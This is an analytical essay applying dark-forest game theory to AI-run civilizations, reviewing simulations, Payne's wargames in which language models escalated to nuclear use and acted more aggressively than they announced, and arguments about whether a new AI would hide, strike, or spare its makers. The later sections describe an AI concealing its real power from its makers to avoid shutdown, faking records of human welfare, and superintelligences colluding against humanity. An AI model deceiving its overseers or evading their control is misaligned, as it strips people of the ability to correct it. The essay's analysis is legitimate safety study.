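In the second simulation, civilizations reason instead of following inherited habits. They also grow, and occasionally one becomes five times more capable in a single step, which imitates a technological explosion. A new civilization starts small and believes almost nobody strikes. It revises this belief by watching what happens to the civilizations it finds, then uses the rules of changkun's theory to decide whether to hide and whom to strike.

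| Neighbor's capability | Share that non-hostile civilizations strike |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About the same | 1% |
| Larger | None |

Overall, non-hostile civilizations struck a median of 36 percent of the civilizations they found. When changkun removed hostile civilizations, the figure was 37 percent. Most newcomers were found and struck before they had found anyone, and only 13 percent survived their first hundred steps. This is close to the dark forest Liu describes, and it arises even without civilizations that want to do harm for its own sake. When all civilizations had the same fixed capability, nobody struck first and 87 percent of newcomers survived.

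Civilizations that saw others destroyed also concluded that the danger was greater and became more willing to strike. When changkun kept beliefs fixed at their starting level, civilizations struck only 14 percent of those they found, and all of them broadcast. Making strikes much more visible to others also reduced the strike rate to 14 percent.

These results depend on attackers losing very little by striking. In the standard version, a civilization that strikes loses 0.05 percent of what it would lose by going extinct. When changkun raised this to 5 percent, civilizations struck only 1 percent of those they found. Kuusela and Roy's civilizations also attacked freely when they lost nothing by attacking, and rarely when they lost something. Neither study has any data for estimating how much an attacker would lose.

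### How machine traits would enter

Neither study compares machines with biological civilizations, but some of their parameters correspond to traits that might distinguish the two.

| Trait | Kuusela and Roy's model | changkun's models |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A discount factor, which isn't one of the variables in the four main experiments | Indirectly, through the cost of a strike relative to the value of survival |
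| Value stability | Moral attitudes never change | A civilization is hostile or non-hostile for life |
| Copies | None | None |
| Attitude to risk | Expected-utility maximizers | Expected-utility maximizers in the second simulation |

The cost comparison in changkun's simulation gives a rough idea of how a longer time horizon would affect the decision to strike. Suppose a civilization gains the same benefit every year and a strike has a fixed cost. If the civilization's discount rate falls from 0.1 percent a year to 0.001 percent, its future becomes a hundred times more valuable, so the cost of a strike relative to that future falls by the same factor, for example from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. With that drop, a civilization in the simulation goes from striking 1 percent of the civilizations it finds to striking 36 percent. The comparison leaves out the greater weight that a patient civilization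 would give to distant retaliation.

Copying would probably have the opposite effect, because it makes attacks less likely to be fatal. If only one attack in a hundred could kill a civilization, giving up 0.05 percent of its future to strike another would be as hard to justify as giving up 5 percent if every attack were fatal. If all civilizations had backups this good, they might behave like those that struck only 1 percent of the time.

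Value drift is harder to add. In Kuusela and Roy's model, a civilization holds back only while it is confident that its neighbor dislikes attacking. If the neighbor's attitude could change after it had overtaken the civilization, that confidence would weaken even if the two currently know each other's values. Neither study tests value drift or varies attitudes to risk, for example by giving civilizations goals that are easy to satisfy.

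### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) was an early attempt to have language models run simulated civilizations. Each civilization manages its military, technology, production, consumption and stored resources. When it discovers another, it can express friendship, cooperate or fight. But the prompt for militarist civilizations tells the model that it lives in a "dark forest universe" where everyone hides like a sniper and looks for chances to eliminate threats, so an attack by such a civilization would mainly show that the model had followed its instructions.

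*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more demanding test, in which pairs of AI models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The thirty or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these options described in words, without numbers showing how aggressive each one was.

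All three models used nuclear weapons often. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached at least the level shown.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the change was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. A player that chooses less aggressive actions has more room for such accidents before reaching all-out war. That margin would matter even more between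 stars, where a message explaining the mistake might take decades to arrive.

The models never used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 percent of moves. Payne also found that threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. This weakens the case that machine civilizations could keep the peace by threatening retaliation, although the models made these threats during a crisis, and a standing commitment to retaliate would be made before one.

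### Deadlines and reputations

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine did not, which is the closest the tests come to varying the time horizon. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, its typical peak rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of strategic nuclear strikes, and it won six of eight games. In a repeated game, a known final round removes the threat of future punishment, so theory predicts greater aggression near a deadline. But Claude Sonnet 4 typically reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat with or without a deadline, so the lack of a deadline didn't make every model more peaceful. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to GPT-5.2's change.

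A rising neighbor can impose a deadline even on a machine civilization with a very long horizon. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 played a declining power. On the last turn, it announced a nuclear alert and then threatened strategic strikes, arguing that accepting its rival's gains would set off a chain of further losses. That resembles the reasoning behind preventive war, even though the scenario had no explicit deadline.

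Peaceful records were also misleading. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes doing less than it announced. Gemini 3 Flash cited this record and predicted a conventional mobilization. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 launched its expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. The same fixed goals may have led GPT-5.2 first to restraint and then to attack as it ran out of time to avoid defeat.

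At low levels of conflict, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched what it had announced. Once nuclear weapons were involved, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An observer that relied on its record in low-level conflicts would therefore have underestimated how aggressively it would act in nuclear ones.

### Are machines more restrained than people?

The evidence that Payne reviews doesn't support the hope that machines, which needn't feel fear or anger, would handle a crisis more calmly than humans. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and changes in the scenario's framing strongly influenced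 them.

Payne's games had no human players. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises know that people will die. It would be better to compare the models with people playing the same game, who might also use nuclear weapons more freely than a president would. Lamparth and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but only for one crisis and with an older generation of models.

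Models also differ from one another. In a 2025 tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, which Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne sees striking parallels between these styles and those in the nuclear games, which used newer models. If he is right, some dispositions can persist from one model to the next. That is weak support for value stability, because the newer models came from the same companies and followed soon after the older ones.

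### The trouble with playing a part

Language models learn from human writing, which includes much about nuclear strategy and probably Liu's novels and arguments about them. In Payne's games, Gemini 3 Flash's output explicitly invoked the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase from Cold War strategy. When a model playing a president orders a strike, it may be continuing a kind of story found in its training data. An AI descended from an alien species would have learned from different stories, and after millions of years of redesign it might have little in common with the system its makers first built.

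Payne's game also encourages aggression. Most games ended in a knockout, and the rest went to whichever side was ahead at the end. A player who survives may therefore still lose, whereas two civilizations around different stars can both survive and keep everything they have. The instructions also gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant style of leadership, which accounts for part of its attitude to risk. Learning about the models' own attitudes would require varying the role while keeping the military situation the same.

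The models also have nothing comparable to lose, since losing a simulated war doesn't destroy them or kill anyone. If a model treats the exercise as fiction, both attacks and restraint are weak evidence of what it would do with real weapons, so more peaceful results wouldn't have been much more reassuring.

The small number of games makes rare choices hard to measure. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out war, and Payne describes this as a firm limit on its behavior. But it appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against a copy of itself. A player with a 5 percent chance of starting such a war in each appearance would still start none in 14 appearances about half the time.

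Still, the tests count against the idea that machines would be cautious merely because they are machines. Three language models with similar training behaved quite differently under the same rules, and one changed its behavior when it had a deadline. The AI successors of unrelated species would presumably vary more. Someone who knew only that a neighboring civilization was run by AI would have little basis for predicting whether it would strike first.

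## How might AI-driven civilizations treat one another?

A civilization may not know what an AI-driven neighbor wants, but it may be able to judge how old the neighbor is, how far it has spread and whether the two are related. These facts affect the strike condition, d × (p − f) > k/V. As before, p is the chance that a civilization suffers an attack if it refrains from striking, f is the chance if it strikes, d is the chance that an attack is fatal, k is the value it gives up to strike, and V is the value of its future. The table gives illustrative values for four encounters.

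| Who is deciding | f | d | k/V | Strike only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old, dispersed machine civilization facing another | Nearly 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | No value is high enough |
| An old machine civilization facing a young biological one | 0.06 | 0.01 | Near 0 | 0.06 |
| One branch of a civilization facing another | 0.37 | 0.9 | Near 0 | 0.37 |
| A new AI in one planetary system facing unknown older powers | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Unknown | It has no target |

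### Two old machine civilizations

Suppose two machine civilizations each have a thousand sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of being unknown to the other side. If survivors retaliate, a first strike will almost certainly provoke retaliation, so striking isn't worthwhile even against a neighbor that is certain to attack. Each side can work out that the other faces the same risk, so each has less reason to expect an attack.

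If survivors have only a 10 percent chance of finding the attacker and retaliating, f falls to 0.145, as in the earlier example. But with d at 0.01, even an attack that is certain to come threatens only 1 percent of a civilization's future. A strike that uses up 0.1 percent of that future is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.245.

Fear is therefore a weak motive for war between two such civilizations, and the remaining motive is greed. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) gives diminishing returns as one reason to expect restraint. Extra material resources bring less and less benefit, so an advanced society may have little incentive to keep expanding. This applies to civilizations with goals that can be satisfied, but not to one whose utility rises in proportion to its resources.

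The other reason to expect cooperation is evolutionary. Vallstrom explains morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and argues that AIs that evolve will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. But evolution needs variation, and a civilization that constantly corrects copying errors to keep its values fixed removes most of it. Cooperation also evolves most easily among those who deal with each other often. Two civilizations 500 light-years apart need a thousand years to exchange a message and a reply, so any cooperative habits would have to develop within each civilization and might not extend to strangers.

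### An old machine civilization and a young biological one

A young civilization on a single planet is much easier to destroy. If a strike succeeds 99 percent of the time and the chance of an onlooker's response is 5 percent, f is only 0.06. But the old civilization also has little to fear from the young one. With d at 0.01 and p at 0.2, striking raises the old civilization's chance of survival by about 0.14 percentage points. If contacting or just studying the planet is worth more than 0.14 percent of the old civilization's future, it does better to leave the planet alone.

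A spacefaring civilization probably wouldn't want another's planet for its materials. Korhonen points out that a civilization able to live on starships must already recycle nearly everything, and could get what it lacked from asteroids and gas giants. He also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Trade between stars would mostly be in information.

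A civilization a billion years old would also have had time to station automated sentinels in most planetary systems. Korhonen argues that if it were hostile, waiting until its victims had developed technology would be a deeply flawed strategy. Humanity's survival is then some evidence that no such hostile civilization is nearby. Suppose there were a 50 percent chance that one existed, and a 90 percent chance that, if it did, it would have destroyed life on Earth by now. Our survival would lower the chance that it exists to about 9 percent. But this inference may be weaker than it looks, because nobody is left to make it on planets where life was destroyed early.

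The young civilization becomes more threatening when it starts building starships. Korhonen considers a probe like Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s, heading for Earth at 12 percent of the speed of light. By his rough estimate, a telescope as good as Hubble might detect its heat only 12 to 24 hours before impact. The probe would carry the energy of about 145 billion tons of TNT, more than twenty times his figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. A civilization with a thousand sites could survive the impact, but another young civilization on one planet might not, so humanity's first interstellar probe might most frighten neighbors as vulnerable as we are.

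A young civilization can't protect itself by striking an old one, because f and d are both close to 1. Its radio signals may protect it a little. Korhonen notes that a paranoid civilization has to consider that a message might be bait, sent to expose hostile civilizations so that someone else can destroy them. For a would-be attacker, that possibility raises w, the chance that an onlooker responds.

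### Two branches of one origin

Two branches of the same machine civilization would share a history and perhaps most of their software, so each would know far more about the other than a stranger would. That knowledge would help each estimate the other's intentions, but it would also make an attack more effective.

Suppose two branches of a civilization each have a software attack with a 90 percent chance of disabling every copy of the other. Spreading copies across a thousand sites then gives almost no protection. If one branch thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will attack, waiting carries a 27 percent risk of being disabled. Striking first risks retaliation, either from the target if the attack fails or from onlookers. That risk is 14.5 percent if the only onlookers are strangers with a 5 percent chance of responding, so the branch should strike. The risk is 37 percent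 if other branches are watching and have a 30 percent chance of responding, so the branch should refrain.

The danger grows as the branches diverge. At a 0.1 percent risk of attack per millennium, as in the earlier example, p passes 0.145 after about 157,000 years and 0.37 after about 460,000. Watchful relatives would therefore add roughly 300,000 years before a strike seemed worthwhile. Those relatives might also diverge and lose interest in keeping the peace.

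Branches have an advantage over strangers because they begin in the same place. Before they separate, they can inspect one another's machines and build the jointly controlled AI that strangers would struggle to agree on. They could also give each branch a different software design. These precautions would be much harder to arrange once the branches were light-years apart.

A recent copy can also use its own decision to predict its relative's. If the two still reason alike, a copy that decides to hold back can expect that the other has probably decided the same. Whether that should influence its decision depends on its *decision theory*, its rule for choosing among actions.

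### A new AI that cannot tell whether it is alone

The most exposed of these civilizations is an AI that has just replaced or outgrown its makers and is still confined to one planetary system. One attack could destroy everything it has, and its makers may have been broadcasting their location for a century. It can't deter or strike an enemy it hasn't found, so its choice is whether to hide or spread.

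Spreading would eventually make an AI civilization safer, but could make it less safe at first. In the earlier example of traceable sites, a civilization needed more than 600 sites to be as safe as it had been with one. A new AI therefore has a reason to wait until it can get through this stage quickly. Fast probes would help. At 10 percent of the speed of light, they might reach 10,000 systems before a weapon could arrive from 500 light-years away, compared with about ten systems at 1 percent.

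Suppose expanding now with slow probes carries a 5 percent risk of destruction, and expanding later with fast ones carries a 1 percent risk. If staying hidden adds a risk of 0.1 percent per millennium, waiting is safer as long as the AI can develop the faster probes within about 41,000 years. Naudé suggests a civilization might also delay expansion to build up its technology and wealth, because in a race to colonize, the side with more resources can pre-empt the other.

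A patient AI loses very little by waiting. If it values every year of a billion-year future equally, delaying expansion by 1,000 years gives up a millionth of that future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of destruction by more than one in a million. An AI that discounts the future at 0.1 percent a year would lose about 63 percent of the value of expanding from the same delay. A long time horizon is therefore a strong reason to hide at first, even if the AI thinks hostile powers probably don't exist.

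Dhillon (2025), in *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, describes how an AI might hide from older civilizations. Biological life is slow to copy and hard to move between stars, so these civilizations might not see it as a serious competitor. A machine intelligence that expanded quickly or visibly broke away from its makers might look more dangerous. Dhillon therefore advises the AI to grow only through projects that look like ordinary human progress, such as research stations, renewable energy and a lunar base, and to avoid sudden jumps in energy use and large, unusual transmissions. Restricting its growth too much could also make it stand out. Dhillon rejects announcing peaceful intentions, because others might think the announcement was a trick.

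Dhillon presents this as a strategy for the worst case, in which being seen could be fatal, and doesn't claim that the universe is hostile. Even in that case, the camouflage works only if the hunters fear machines much more than biological species. In Liu's argument, they fear any civilization that might advance suddenly, including an expanding human one. The camouflage would also fail against sentinels close enough to see who was running the projects.

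On Earth, this strategy would mean concealing the AI's real power from many of the people working on its projects. Anyone who discovered the deception would have good reason to try to shut the AI down. A new AI therefore has to consider how its makers would react to its hiding, as well as how distant observers would react to its expansion.

### What one neighbor would tell us

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) proposes a way out of the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe. It argues that finding a civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more we haven't observed, and hence that some mechanism may be keeping civilizations from attacking us. If each side assumed the other was unlikely to attack, they would avoid the trap.

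Finding one civilization nearby would be strong evidence that civilizations are common. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that they are so rare that the chance of finding one within 100 light-years is one in a million, and 1 percent sure that they are common enough to make that chance one in ten. After finding one, we should be about 99.9 percent sure that they are common. The main exception is a neighbor that isn't independent of us or of other civilizations. For example, life might have spread from one star to the next, in which case two civilizations close together would be little evidence about the rest of the galaxy.

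The second step depends on what keeps most civilizations alive. They might be peaceful, or attacks might rarely work. But it might also be that nearly all of them are hiding, so attackers find few victims. Hiding would not protect two civilizations that had already found each other.

Suppose these three explanations start out equally likely. If the explanation is hiding, a neighbor that has found us has a 50 percent chance of attacking. Otherwise, it has a 1 percent chance. The overall chance of attack is then about 17 percent, above the 14.5 percent that justifies a strike in the starting case. Now suppose we learn that the neighbor has lived in plain sight for a million years. If the chance of that happening was 1 percent in a galaxy where everyone hides and 90 percent under either of the other explanations, the chance that it attacks us falls to about 1.3 percent.

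The inference is most reassuring when the neighbor has been visible for a long time. The neighbor would learn less from finding us, because humans have had radio for little more than a century. It might know that life on Earth had survived for billions of years, but not whether others usually tolerate a technological civilization here. Jebari and Asker's solution requires both sides to expect restraint, and a young civilization may have better evidence of restraint than its older neighbor.

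More civilizations also mean more possible onlookers. *First Attack, Final Offensive* gives an example with a known aggressor in which the case for striking can fail once the chance that at least one unobserved civilization acts exceeds 44.5 percent. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of acting, 59 unobserved civilizations are enough to pass that threshold.

### Rules among older powers

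Shared norms might govern how AI-driven civilizations treat one another. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that a new superintelligence may find that more powerful beings, which he calls the "cosmic host", already exist and have rules for how others should behave. These beings might share values because advanced societies develop in similar ways, or they might coordinate through contact. Even without contact, they could predict one another's choices and adjust their own.

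Bostrom thinks a newcomer could have both prudential and moral reasons to follow such rules. The prudential reason is that its own future might depend on how the host treats it. He illustrates the moral reason with a train compartment where everyone else has asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to shut it may still have reason to respect their wishes. He suggests that humans should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist too strongly on its own goals.

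Such a norm would reduce the incentive to strike by lowering p if most civilizations obeyed it, and by raising f if onlookers punished those that didn't. In the starting case, increasing the chance of punishment by onlookers from 5 to 50 percent raises f from 0.145 to 0.55. But the host's rules might not protect everyone. Powerful civilizations could agree never to attack one another, but to destroy any newcomer that expanded without permission.

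Bostrom concludes that a cosmic host probably exists, but much of his case relies on possibilities other than neighbors in our galaxy. The host could be running our world as a simulation, live in another universe or be a god. It could also be a superintelligence that humans have yet to build. He thinks other civilizations in the observable universe are far from certain, and arguably not even likely. A host in another universe couldn't send a fleet to punish a first strike here, though Bostrom thinks it might influence us indirectly if we cared what it did elsewhere.

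The argument also assumes a great deal about alien minds. The older powers must be rational in a sense we would recognize, able to coordinate over great distances, and interested in what happens outside their own territory. Their preferences must give newcomers some reason to comply, and a new superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 17 percent.

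Octopuses solve problems well but have never developed anything like human technology or morality, so intelligent life that evolved elsewhere might not have minds like ours. AI civilizations could still converge on similar rules if only a few arrangements can sustain a large, long-lived society. But if a rule survives only because one civilization can force it on all the others, enforcing it is domination, and a newcomer has much less moral reason to obey.

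Bostrom suggests that a new AI's cooperativeness could matter more to the others it encounters than its particular goals. He thinks cooperativeness depends partly on how easily the AI's goals are satisfied. He observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI whose utility increased linearly with the number of galaxies would value the two options equally, and would be a more dangerous neighbor. Bostrom also suggests that it could be technically easier to build a superintelligence with easily satisfied goals than to build one fully aligned with what humans want.

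### Why a new AI might spare its makers

Even an AI that cared nothing for its makers could have a reason to spare them if a stronger civilization might one day learn how the AI had treated them. Killing them is irreversible, and a spacefaring AI would give up little energy by leaving them alone, since Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If the AI valued its future in proportion to the energy it could use, leaving humans all the sunlight that reaches Earth would be worthwhile even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a civilization that would otherwise punish it by taking 0.1 percent of its future.

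Early on, however, humans might concern the AI more than energy does, because they could switch it off or build a rival. If sparing them added a 0.1 percent risk that the AI would be destroyed, the remote chance of a small punishment would be far too weak a reason to spare them. The argument therefore works best once humans can no longer threaten the AI, but the AI might already have removed them by then.

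If the observer could find out what had happened, a *causal decision theory*, which recommends actions for their consequences, would be enough to give the AI a reason to spare its makers. But the AI might instead keep them in misery and send out false records of their happiness, which would defeat the purpose of the punishment unless the observer had some way to check.

A more speculative version of the argument works even if the observer learns nothing. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of later meeting a stronger AI that must decide whether to spare it. The stronger AI doesn't know what happened to the humans, but it reasons similarly, so its choice matches the first AI's choice 60 percent of the time. If they meet, the first AI has a 60 percent chance of being spared if it spared the humans and a 40 percent chance if it killed them. Sparing the humans is therefore associated with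 an overall chance of survival that is 2 percentage points higher.

Causal decision theory ignores this difference, because nothing the AI does to humans will change the stronger AI's decision. Evidential decision theory counts it, because it recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Functional decision theory also counts it if the two choices match because both AIs use the same decision procedure. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what that procedure does wherever it is used.

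Evidential reasoning could also favor killing. If the AI thought that ruthless AIs usually survived, its own ruthlessness would be evidence that it would survive too. An AI that reasoned this way might therefore spare or kill its makers depending on what it believed about AIs it had never met.

Both versions also depend on a real chance of meeting another civilization, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate that we may well be alone in the observable universe. If the chance of meeting a stronger AI were 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, sparing the makers would be associated with a chance of survival only 0.02 percentage points higher. That might still be enough reason for an AI to spare them if doing so were safe and took few resources. But "spared" could mean living in one guarded settlement with no say in the future, so even if this argument succeeds, it is a poor substitute for building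 an AI that cares about people.

### Should Earth hurry?

Naudé, whose game-theoretic models predict that aliens would strike first, concludes that humanity should develop AI faster. He argues that we may need it to detect and resist alien civilizations, and that slowing down would leave us further behind them. He grants that our own AI could be dangerous, but thinks it would give us at least a small chance of surviving an alien AI that may otherwise eventually drive us extinct.

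This might justify building advanced AI eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry. Naudé cites an estimate that we should encounter an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. Suppose a hostile one is certain to arrive at some unknown time within that period. Delaying AI by a century would matter only if the aliens arrived during that century, and the chance of that is one in 5 million. If the delay reduced the risk of building a disastrous AI by more than that, waiting would be safer. Even if the risk of an alien attack were as high as 0.1 percent per century, a reduction in AI risk of slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would justify the delay.

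Building advanced AI sooner might not help us much in a conflict with another civilization. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. A civilization that had used even a small part of that head start would be far ahead of us whether we built advanced AI this century or next.

A better objection to delay is that it could become permanent. Bostrom thinks lost time itself matters little on an astronomical scale, but that most delays would make it more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and the pause ends naturally as competitors catch up. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium, and the political support and enforcement agencies behind it might grow stronger over time. He expects the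 moratorium to reduce the chance of superintelligence ever arriving more than the developer's pause would. Someone worried about aliens could therefore support a pause with a clear end but oppose an indefinite ban.

Naudé also recommends sustained economic growth, so that humanity can afford to build advanced AI and expand into the galaxy. Yet he suggests that keeping radio silence may be wise, and repeats a warning against looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. These aims will eventually conflict. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach a millionth of the Sun's output in about 850 years and all of it in about 1,550. By then humanity's waste heat would be conspicuous.

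People have time to avoid this. They could improve their technology without increasing their energy use at the same rate, and could put off expanding until they knew more about the galaxy. Naudé's third recommendation, more research into the Fermi paradox, would help with that decision and doesn't require anyone to hurry or become more visible.

### Several superintelligences on one planet

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, Albert Wenger applies dark-forest reasoning to AIs on Earth and argues against a Manhattan Project to build a single artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nuclear deterrence became possible only because spies passed the secrets of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which left two powers able to destroy each other. Wenger thinks several ASIs might restrain one another in the same way. Each might also stay "dark" by limiting the resources it accumulates,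 so that the others don't notice and attack it.

The number of ASIs strongly affects the strike condition. Suppose a surprise attack by one ASI disarms its target 90 percent of the time. If there are only two ASIs, f is 0.1. If there are ten, and each of the eight onlookers has an independent 10 percent chance of responding, f rises to about 0.61. This supports Wenger's preference for many ASIs over a few. But if the eight are so similar that they all decide alike, the chance that any of them responds is only 10 percent, and f is 0.19.

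Deterrence also takes time to develop. Korhonen notes that in the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, it couldn't have counted on winning a preventive war. But an ASI that became superhuman first might be able to disable its rivals before they could retaliate. Wenger's argument therefore holds only if the ASIs develop at a similar pace or the later ones have backups that the leader can't reach.

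Rival ASIs on one planet have some advantages over rivals around different stars. They can communicate in a fraction of a second and may be able to inspect each other's code and hardware. Humans can monitor the power going into data centers, which makes it harder for an ASI to grow in secret. But the ASIs would compete for the same electricity and chips, whereas interstellar civilizations each have their own star.

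Short distances also leave less time to correct mistakes. Korhonen argues that interstellar deterrence avoids a major drawback of nuclear deterrence, the need to keep large forces on alert and risk accidents. A weapon that takes decades to arrive leaves plenty of time to prepare a response. ASIs on Earth could attack each other's software within seconds, so each would have a reason to respond automatically, before any human could check whether the alarm was real.

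Wenger acknowledges that several ASIs might join forces against humanity. Being able to read each other's code could help them do this, just as it could help them keep the peace. Deterrence among the ASIs wouldn't by itself protect people, who might be unable to retaliate against any of them.
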